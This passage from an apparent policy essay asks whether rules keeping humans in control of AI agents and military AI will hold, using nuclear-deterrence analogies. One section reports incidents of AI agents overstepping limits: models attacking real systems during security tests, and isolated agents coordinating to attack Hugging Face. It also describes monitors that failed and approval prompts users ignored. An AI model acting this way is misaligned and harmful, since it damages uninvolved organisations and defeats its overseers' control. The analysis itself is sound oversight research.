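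The United States would find it hard to make such a promise credible before gaining that power. It might be sincere today but much more tempted to break the promise later, when other countries could no longer punish it. Its leaders might also change, or want different things once they had so much power.

International relations theory suggests that a promise is more believable if whoever makes it loses something by making it or would lose something by breaking it. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of loss.

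| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | A dominant state may no longer care |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI systems follow written limits | An aggressive state would pay too, to avoid an attack |
| Instalment | Over time, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same work | As for sunk costs |
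| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | Assets held by a third party | The sum may look trivial to a state with powerful AI |

The timing of a loss affects whether it deters an aggressive government from breaking its promise. Let *V* be what the government would gain by using its advantage, and let *m* be the loss. If it loses *m* only when it breaks the promise, it compares *V* − *m* with zero, so it keeps the promise when *m* is at least as large as *V*. If it loses *m* in either case, it compares *V* − *m* with −*m*, so breaking the promise is better by *V*, however large *m* is.

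Patell and Guest propose measures the United States could begin soon. It could hold regular talks with adversaries, appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, and write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike and close the exceptions that let presidents delay telling it about covert action. The Defense Department could stop withholding details of secret AI-derived weapons programmes from most members of the responsible committees.

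None of these would be enough alone, though several together might be. Some could also backfire, because adversaries might take new rules for AI-derived weapons as a sign that such weapons are close.

Their more speculative ideas would do more to change what the United States could gain. It could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, where the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Or it could set some of its important systems to lock automatically if it struck first. The 2015 agreement with Iran had a loosely similar mechanism, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

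Patell and Guest expect restraint to be hardest to demonstrate when adversaries are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. Reassuring them would then take a large political effort and technical breakthroughs. Reassurance is more feasible if adversaries doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain it, or that the United States would want to use it against them. A promise of restraint then only has to reduce their fear enough to make waiting look better than war. If they expect to catch up, the promise also only has to last until they do.

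Early action is important because some of this helpful uncertainty will disappear as AI improves. The proposals also concern attacks on other countries, which are usually hard to hide. Removing human approval is much easier to conceal, so penalizing it would deter less without better monitoring.

### A reward that grows with the agents' skill

A nuclear weapon costs money to build and maintain, and its owner hopes never to fire it. The Brookings Institution put American spending on nuclear forces from 1940 to 1996 at $5.5 trillion. By contrast, an AI agent that works without waiting for a person can produce something useful every day, so a developer that keeps the approval rule gives up part of that benefit.

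How much a developer gives up by holding the line depends on how often its agents succeed alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23 per cent in March. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, but this much use suggests that the company finds the agents valuable.

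AI agents' skill is very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding for inference, the process of running a finished model. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. OpenAI says people are still central to AI development.

A simple calculation shows how success rates affect the temptation to stop checking. Suppose a person needs 30 minutes to check each result and catches every failure. If the company drops the check, it saves 30 minutes on every task but lets every failure through. If the agents succeed at a share *s* of tasks, dropping the check pays whenever an uncaught failure costs less than

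30 / (1 − *s*) minutes

| Success rate | Where it comes from | Cost of failure below which dropping the check pays |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 39 minutes |
| 46% | The same kind of task, October | 56 minutes |
| 79% | Monitoring training runs, October | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| 95% | Hypothetical | 10 hours |

The 30 minutes is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. When the success rate doubled between March and October, the break-even cost rose by less than half. A further rise from 79 to 95 per cent would more than quadruple it. The pressure to remove people therefore grows slowly while agents are unreliable and very fast once they rarely fail. Waiting for approval adds to this pressure, because an agent that finishes at midnight and needs approval at nine in the morning loses nine hours on top of the 30 minutes the check takes.

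Developers can get much of the benefit of AI agents without crossing the line, because supervised agents are already productive. In that respect, they resemble states that gain influence from the ability to build a nuclear bomb and don't need to build one. But such a state usually has little use for a bomb until it faces a serious threat, whereas a developer could benefit from unsupervised agents in everyday work.

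For the same reason, a fixed penalty becomes less effective over time. Suppose unsupervised research is worth $50 million a month to a developer that has posted a bond, which it forfeits if caught. With a 68 per cent chance of detection within a year, as in the earlier invented example, the bond must be at least $882 million to outweigh a year's gain of $600 million. If better agents double the gain, the bond must double too.

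### What a developer would lose

The risk of accidents is a strong reason to keep human approval for important decisions. If an uncaught failure would waste 160 hours of work, a 30-minute check is worthwhile until agents succeed more than 99.7 per cent of the time. A company therefore has good reason to stop checking tasks whose failure would waste little work long before it stops checking major training runs. A narrow rule that covers only consequential acts is easier to keep than a broad one, because the company also has its own interest in checking those acts.

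This protection is weaker if the damage falls on others. Suppose an unchecked task has a one in ten million chance of causing $1 billion of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $100, so a check that costs $50 of staff time is worthwhile for society. A company that expects to pay only a tenth of the damage counts the harm as $10 and skips the check. Full liability would make the company count the whole $100 if courts could trace the harm to it and it could afford to pay. Neither condition may hold for a very large accident.

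Reputation can also deter a breach, but only if others find out and care. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to benefit. A developer's customers might be equally forgiving if its products improved. They would probably react more strongly to an accident than to a broken rule that harmed nobody, so a company that breaks its rule and avoids accidents may suffer almost no damage to its reputation.

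People inside a company can want restraint even when its business incentives favor speed. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI described its faster research in September while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers. He called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. These two measures create different incentives, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its competitors, whereas a mandatory rule, if governments enforce it, restrains the competitors too.

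That benefit from rivals' restraint may be the best commercial reason to obey a shared rule. Suppose a developer secretly stops asking for approval and gains *g* a month until the others find out after *D* months. They then drop their rules too, and for the rest of a period of *H* months the developer is worse off by *v* a month than if everyone had held back. Breaking the rule pays if

*gD* > *v*(*H* − *D*)

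Over three years, if a violation is discovered after 12 months, the developer does better by complying when *v* is at least half of *g*. If discovery takes 24 months, *v* must be at least twice *g*. Faster detection therefore makes restraint more attractive even when nobody plans to punish the violator, because it shortens the time in which only the violator benefits.

If the developer believes that a rival has already broken the rule, there is no mutual restraint left to protect, so *v* is zero. Competitors outside the agreement also reduce *v*, especially if their models are only a few months behind, so a shared rule can lose its commercial value even if every member obeys it.

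### Europe's proposed "AI latency"

In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) recommend a form of hedging. They argue that Europe can't afford to compete with the most advanced American and Chinese models. Building a fully independent set of European digital technologies might cost $300 billion and take a decade. Relying entirely on foreign models would leave Europe with no alternative if it lost access to them.

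One proposal is "AI latency", the ability to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis, with Japan's nuclear latency as the example. A group of willing European countries would practise adapting openly available models and invest in shared data, computing power and specialist training. Governments would learn to switch suppliers so they could replace a model without interrupting public services.

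The countries would also agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions or the loss of a service that important industries depend on. Ward-Jackson and McBride want a commitment like NATO's Article 5, under which allies treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Without an agreed trigger, they expect the governments to be paralysed when they most need to act.

The nuclear comparison is useful for planning but less exact as an account of deterrence. A latent nuclear state threatens to punish an attacker, whereas Europe would mainly reduce the damage a supplier could do by cutting it off, which strategists call deterrence by denial. This approach requires much less reassurance to others, because nobody would fear a second-best European model. Europe would not be preparing to break a promise either, since no rule forbids it to build one.

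The proposal also shows why latency in AI may spread more easily than nuclear latency. Ward-Jackson and McBride expect the same engineers and computing power to help European companies in peacetime, so the hedge would recover part of its cost. Each participating country would then have the models, hardware and staff to run agents unsupervised if it chose to. Independence from foreign suppliers may justify this, but any later agreement on autonomy would have to bind and monitor more countries with that capability.

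### Signs that incentives are shifting

A holder's incentives can change long before its behaviour does. These developments would justify checking more often whether a rule still holds:

- Agents begin to succeed alone at nearly all of the consequential tasks that the rule covers. Gains on small tasks matter less.
- Approval causes longer delays, for instance because agents finish more work overnight while the number of approvers stays the same.
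- Customers start to pay more for unattended work, or insurers stop charging extra for it.
- A competitor drops its rule, or others come to believe that it has, whether or not they are right.
- The holder refuses to renew a bond, a notice period or an outside audit that it used to accept. It may have other reasons, but it is also making a breach cheaper.
- A government bound by a rule faces a serious military threat. China's push for a bomb followed a confrontation with the United States in 1954–55, and South Korea's programme followed repeated attacks from the North.

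## Finding who can lift the rule and how it erodes without a decision

A shift in incentives leads to a breach only if someone acts on it, so an observer needs to know who can change the rule and how many others would have to agree. Khamenei's ruling against nuclear weapons depended on his personal authority, so his death was enough to put it in doubt. A rule can also lose its force without being reworded, when the people who apply it grow careless or read it more loosely.

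### Tracing authority

Six questions cover most of what an observer needs to find out:

1. *Where is the rule that actually applies?* A setting or a contract may be narrower than the public statement.
2. *Who can change it, grant an exception, or decide what its words mean?* The easiest of these routes matters most.
3. *How fast could that person act?*
4. *Whose consent is necessary?* A body that must agree can block a change, but a body that only gives advice cannot.
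5. *Must anyone tell outsiders, and would they hear before or after the change?*
6. *Who else could force a change?* A court, a government or a large customer may have this power even if the rule does not mention them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives most of the answers. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors but cannot veto changes to the policy. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a list of the differences, on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders can see what changed but may get no warning.

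Reinterpreting the policy is easier than amending it. The officer who proposes changes also makes the judgement calls on what the policy means, and the duty to publish covers new versions of the policy but not new interpretations of it.

### Forms of rule, from easiest to hardest to reverse

The times in this table are rough judgements, except for treaties, where the notice period is usually in the text.

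| Form of rule | Who can reverse it | Fastest reversal | Warning to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal setting | A user, manager or administrator | Seconds | None |
| Published company policy | Executives or a board | Days | Often none before the change |
| Executive directive | A president, minister or agency | Hours | None if the directive is secret |
| Statute | A legislature | Months | Public debate and a vote |
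| Treaty | All members together, or one member for itself by leaving | Three months or more to leave | Formal notice |

A contract is harder to change than a company policy but easier than a statute. Neither side can rewrite it alone, but the stronger side can insist on new terms at renewal. Treaties are the hardest to change because no single state can alter the text for everyone, although leaving one may be quicker than repealing a law. For example, a US president was able to withdraw his country from the 2015 agreement with Iran, in which seven governments took part.

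The ranking shows how hard a rule's text is to change, but a government can disobey a rule without changing its text. Japan's parliament backed the principle of keeping nuclear weapons out of the country, while its governments privately allowed exceptions. A rule that is hard to repeal may encourage this, because a government that cannot change the wording has more reason to reinterpret it or ignore violations.

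A statute can also leave out the details needed to make it work. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping an AI system, and none fully set out how to coordinate a stop or when the system could run again. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or something similar. Perez notes that such provisions rarely specify who may press the button or who is accountable if nobody presses it in time.

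### Google's weapons pledge

In June 2018 Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies made mainly to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. The company called its principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions. It also said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

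Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, after six years and eight months. Fortune (2025) reported that when a news agency asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a company blog post that did not mention the old promises. A letter published by Senator Markey's office criticized the post for mentioning the change only in vague terms. An outsider had to compare the old and new versions to learn that Google had dropped a prohibition.

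Google's post, *Responsible AI*, justifies the change by citing a "global competition" for AI leadership and arguing that democracies should lead and that companies should support national security. In place of the prohibition, Google promised to assess whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweigh the risks. The new principles also call for "appropriate human oversight". Google applies these tests to itself. The 2018 text gave no one outside the company a say over removing the pledge, so it lasted only as long as Google's leaders wanted it.

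The effect became clearer in 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. The Next Web reports that the contract permits "any lawful government purpose". More than 580 employees had signed a letter urging the chief executive to refuse, and the company confirmed the deal a day later. Fortune (2026) described the episode as a test of whether employees have any real power over how their work is used. In terms of the six questions, Google's leaders did not need the employees' consent.

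The contract includes wording against using the system for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". According to Tom's Hardware, it also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. The Pentagon therefore decides in practice what counts as appropriate oversight and control. Google showed some restraint when it withdrew from a Pentagon competition to build autonomous drone swarms after an internal ethics review, but that decision covered one project, and the company could decide differently on the next.

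### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Large AI developers publish frameworks that link more dangerous capabilities to stricter safeguards. Some of these rules now depend openly on what competitors do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a "marginal risk" clause that lets the company lower its safeguards for a type of dangerous capability if a rival releases a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and remain more protective than the rival. An internal group advises on safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

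These conditions limit the size of each reduction but not the number of reductions. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI is at 90 when a rival releases a comparable system at 60. OpenAI could drop to 61 and still be more protective than the rival. If another rival then released a comparable system at 40, OpenAI could drop to 41. The requirement not to increase overall risk offers less protection each time, because each careless release has already raised the baseline risk. The least careful developer with a comparable system would in effect set the minimum safeguards for every developer with such a clause.

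In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 and dropped its commitment to adequate safeguards whatever its competitors did. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause but did not lower any safeguards already in place.

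The policy still requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead and strong evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model. The second is when every relevant competitor can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither covers a close race with at least one careless rival, when restraint would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

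There is a good argument for conditional rules. A company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, and an unconditional promise reassures no one if no one expects the company to keep it. But a conditional rule depends on information about rivals, and supervised and unsupervised work look almost the same from outside. A developer that cannot tell whether its competitors comply has to guess, and it has a commercial interest in guessing that they do not. OpenAI's clause partly guards against this by requiring rigorous confirmation before the company lowers its own requirements.

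These frameworks also restrain autonomy less directly than their titles suggest. OpenAI places the ability to take long sequences of actions without human direction among its "research categories", which have no formal threshold for triggering safeguards. It asks for a report on safeguards against a misaligned model if that model is also highly capable in a tracked area, and postpones further decisions until the category "matures".

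### When a government presses the holder

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The company refused to remove these limits, and in February 2026 the Trump administration designated it a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The label marks a supplier as unsafe for the armed forces to depend on.

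The courts have so far disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported that month in "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case".

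The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A developer needs some ability of this kind to enforce limits on how a customer uses its model. If that argument prevails, a developer that wants military contracts has a strong reason to give up technical control, and any remaining limits would exist only in the contract.

Anthropic kept its rule under severe pressure, which is evidence that a company can. But its refusal did not keep the capability from the Pentagon. Tom's Hardware lists Google, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have granted broad access for classified work, and quotes the Pentagon's AI chief on the importance of not depending on one supplier. A company's rule may therefore hold and still fail to limit the activity it was meant to limit if the customer can buy a substitute.

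Four months after the designation, the government pressed Anthropic in the opposite direction. On 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. This was Claude Mythos 5 with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 itself went only to a small group of approved organisations. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

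Perez writes that the government pointed to a demonstrated way around the filters but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do comparable things. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the method, and the government allowed access again in stages, with worldwide access returning on 1 July.

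The government still has not published the order or stated its legal basis. A week before that order, the president had signed an executive order on AI that included a clause against reading it as authority to require government approval of new models. Anyone who had answered the six questions from public documents on 11 June would not have identified the body that acted the next day. The government used export controls, a power designed for other purposes. Perez cites a report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

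An order that a department can impose in hours and lift in under three weeks is fast enough to be a useful response to a breach. But it is a weak basis for lasting restraint, because the department can lift it as privately as it imposed it. Outsiders could see that the models were back, but without published terms they couldn't judge whether the government had got what it wanted.

### Approvals that nobody reads

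A rule can erode through thousands of small decisions by people who have no authority to change it. The best evidence comes from Claude Code. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) appeared in March, the default was for the agent to ask before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, describes how people were using those prompts:

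- Users approved 97 per cent of them. By contrast, they rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented for approval.
- By June, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a standing exception for some type of command. Many of these exceptions covered a whole programming language, which lets the agent run almost anything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
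- A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed altogether.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. During each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more prompts.

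The model that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It stopped 800 that the testers approved and let through six that they stopped. Requiring both approvals would therefore have caught 943, or 89.6 per cent, about half a percentage point more than the model alone.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since it reports that business customers in auto mode complete about 25 per cent more units of code. The testers were working in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. But low stakes alone can hardly explain why they missed the command more often later in a session, and the pattern fits the finding about plans. People seem to stop reviewing carefully when they face dozens of trivial decisions rather than a few meaningful ones.

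Users delegate more as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions from early 2026. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

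Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, although people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. The new method also depends on someone watching, and the longest uninterrupted turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. Among developers who connect to the models directly, some form of human oversight covered 87 per cent of actions on simple tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

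Careless approval had already weakened the rule when Anthropic decided to replace it. The company made auto mode the default for individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, less than five months after introducing it, and announced in October that the change would reach most of its other apps. It justified the change partly by how little attention people paid to the approval prompts.

Whether this was a loss depends on what the rule was for. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but together with the experiment these figures suggest that the automatic check prevents more accidents than manual approval does. If the rule was meant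 to keep a person in charge of what the agent does, it has largely gone, and the people who clicked "approve" 97 per cent of the time had already given up most of that control.

### Changing what the words mean

The holder can also keep a rule but loosen what it requires. A review of Anthropic's first year under its scaling policy found that the company had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic defended as a way to avoid rushed, poorer tests. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of threats its security had to withstand. Anthropic published both changes, and each had a plausible reason. An observer who judged them one at a time might accept both without noticing that each loosened the policy.

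The threshold for automated AI research bears more directly on autonomy. In early February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold then in force, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. The rewrite two weeks later replaced that threshold, and Anthropic revised the replacement in April and again in July. Under the July wording, one way to reach the threshold is for the overall rate of AI progress to double. Steady progress does not meet that test, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

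Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement but has found this difficult to define. The aim is reasonable, but the revised test compares progress with past rates, and AI could take over a large share of the research without triggering it. A separate test covers models that could replace all of the company's research staff.

"Human control" is especially easy to stretch because it can refer to a decision made at any time before the act. Suppose a drone operator selects a vehicle on a screen and approves the attack, and then jamming cuts the signal. If the drone finishes the attack two seconds later, few people would deny that a human made the decision. If it flies on for thirty seconds at 60 kilometres an hour, it covers 500 metres, and by then a bus may have stopped beside the target. If it circles for twenty minutes and attacks another vehicle that looks similar,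 the operator approved little more than a type of target.

An army could describe all three as attacks that a human had approved, and the sealed records that Gubrud and Altmann propose would show a genuine order before each one. To close this loophole, a rule needs to limit how old an approval may be and what may change before the approval lapses.

### When the system crosses the line itself

All of this assumes that people break or weaken the rule, but an AI agent can also take a forbidden step that nobody chose. Enriched uranium, by contrast, stays in its container until someone decides to use it.

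Anthropic examined the four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The test prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The exercises asked the models to attack a fictional target, and the prompts did not specify which systems were off limits, so the models were not clearly defying an explicit ban. But nobody had authorised attacks on real organisations, and the runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours with no person taking part.

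Anthropic published the first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, on 30 July 2026. The company then considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. In September it withdrew that judgement, concluding that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which it calls biased reasoning, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task, which it calls recklessness.

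| Model | What happened | How Anthropic judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed | Most serious; disregarded strong evidence that the internet was real |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it recognised they were real | Tested whether its surroundings were real but misread the results |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
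| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet examined in depth; apparently no worse than the others |

Anthropic restarted the models partway through the incidents and edited the evidence they saw, to separate honest error from something worse. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm as the evidence became clearer but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most of the reruns.

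Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no goals beyond the assigned task and no cooperation between models. It thinks this kind of misbehaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out an attack. METR is to investigate independently, with access to records and staff.

A wrong belief about the internet connection cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in the separate incident reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. The problem has also occurred at another developer. Perez describes an OpenAI test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, set up their own message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security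 staff halted the attack but did not know who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

The usual pressures on a holder have little effect on this kind of breach. A bond or the threat of sanctions may make a developer more careful, but it gives the agent no reason to stop. Whistleblowers cannot report a decision that no employee made. The most direct protection is a barrier or an automatic check that acts faster than a person could. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and that the auto-mode check in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied in depth. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it judged from that reasoning that the environment was simulated.

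In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models took such action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result is a poor guide to how they would act on a real network. Anthropic also could not find a single cause in its training. A government that promises not to build a bomb knows whether it is building one, but a developer can promise in good faith that its agents will not act without permission and learn months later that they already had.

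## Applying the test to three current AI restraints

We can apply the test to three existing or formally proposed restraints. Some AI developers require their agents to ask a human before taking consequential actions. American and Chinese leaders committed in 2024, and apparently again in 2026, to having humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons and other military force. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November 2026 a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger new model is used to help build the next one.

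Each verdict covers the period to the end of 2027. A restraint passes if its holder has its own reasons to keep it, or if detection and response together take less time than a violator needs to gain an advantage. Because detection is uncertain, the timing test also needs a minimum chance of detecting a violation in time. If a violator caught in time loses as much as a successful one gains, any chance above 50 per cent should deter violations. If the gain were larger than the loss, the minimum would be higher.

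Below, a *measured* number comes from a count or data, a *sourced* number is someone's estimate or part of a commitment, and an *assumed* number has no evidence behind it. A calculated number takes the label of its weakest input. None of these restraints has a base rate of its own, and the nuclear hazard of 0.8 per cent a year is probably too low for AI, so the verdicts depend mainly on the other conditions.

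### A developer's rule that its agents must ask first

Anthropic has largely dropped this rule for everyday actions, such as running a command. Users approved almost every prompt, and the company then made automatic review the default. It is less clear whether the rule will survive for acts where a mistake would be serious. The table describes a typical leading developer and the four acts in the earlier worked definition, which include starting a large training run and weakening the monitoring of agents.

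| Condition | Estimate | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Line | A named human approves each act beforehand and can explain it | Assumed |
| Breakout time | Seconds to 2 months | Assumed |
| Time to advantage | 20.5 months, or 6.5 if unsupervised research is twice as fast | Assumed |
| Detection | 73% chance of evidence in time, or 45% in the faster case | Assumed |
| Response time | 3 months | Assumed |
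| Incentives | Agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone, but a failed training run is expensive | 46% sourced |
| Who can lift it | Executives or the board, within days | Assumed |

The rule will probably hold for these four acts until the end of 2027, though confidence in this forecast is low. The main reason is that the developer itself would suffer much of the harm from a bad training run. The rule also passes the timing test in the middle case, at 73 per cent, but every input to that figure is assumed.

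Faster unsupervised research alone could reverse the timing result. The middle case assumes that a violator works 1.3 times as fast as its rivals. At about 1.9 times, the time to advantage falls to 7.4 months. Others would then have 4.4 months to find evidence, with a 50 per cent chance of success. Above that speed, the rule fails the timing test and depends entirely on the developer's own interests.

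Nobody has published a measurement of that speed advantage. The nearest evidence is METR's study of research at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

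These measured figures compare Anthropic with its own past, so they don't directly measure the advantage of unsupervised over supervised work. But they suggest that AI can change the pace of research by roughly enough to reverse the verdict. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Code output would be a worse guide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, a far larger increase than METR found in the models' rate of improvement.

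The approval is the weakest condition, because the person who signs may belong to the team that wants the training run and may not have understood the proposal. Approval also does little good if nobody can stop the agents once they have started. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 per cent of those, nobody stopped the system. Where agents were involved and a stop would have been possible, people mostly lacked the technical means rather than the legal authority. A collection of harmful incidents will tend to leave out systems that someone stopped in time, so the 80 per cent figure does not measure how often attempts to stop AI fail.

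The least burdensome fix is to split the authority to approve between two people. The second, who does not report to the head of research, would have to approve each act separately and be able to halt it afterwards. Assuming a developer carries out 100 such acts a year and each takes a day to review, the reviews would take up about half of one full-time job. A one-day delay would lengthen a two-month training run by less than 2 per cent. But both approvers would still work for the same chief executive, who could overrule or replace them, and both might rely on the same AI-written summary.

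### Human decisions on nuclear weapons and other force

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, welcomes this as part of a growing international consensus, but describes it as nonbinding and "in principle rather than in practice". It was also uncertain whether later American administrations would follow through.

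Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had reached a broader agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and no major operation should begin "without a human being involved".

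These rules differ. A drone that chooses and attacks one truck by itself would break the rule on "any military decisions" but might be too minor to break the other two. A commander who orders an offensive and then leaves every targeting decision to machines would satisfy the rule on launching operations, since a human was involved at the start. Requiring human involvement is also weaker than requiring a human to make the decision.

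No written text settles which version the presidents meant. Voice of America's "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (November 2026) reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. According to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026), China described the two countries as keeping AI "always under human control". That phrase does not mention weapons. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

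Nuclear launch and other uses of force need separate columns, because the incentives are so different.

| Condition | Nuclear launch | Other military force |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Human judgement authorises and executes a launch (sourced) | Humans "involved", either in all decisions or only in major operations (sourced) |
| Breakout time | Months to years to build, connect and test an automatic system (assumed) | Seconds if the weapon already selects targets (sourced), plus months of testing to trust it (assumed) |
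| Time to advantage | No gain in peacetime; minutes in a crisis (assumed) | Hours to weeks of fighting (assumed) |
| Detection time | Years, if ever (assumed) | Months after an attack, if ever (assumed) |
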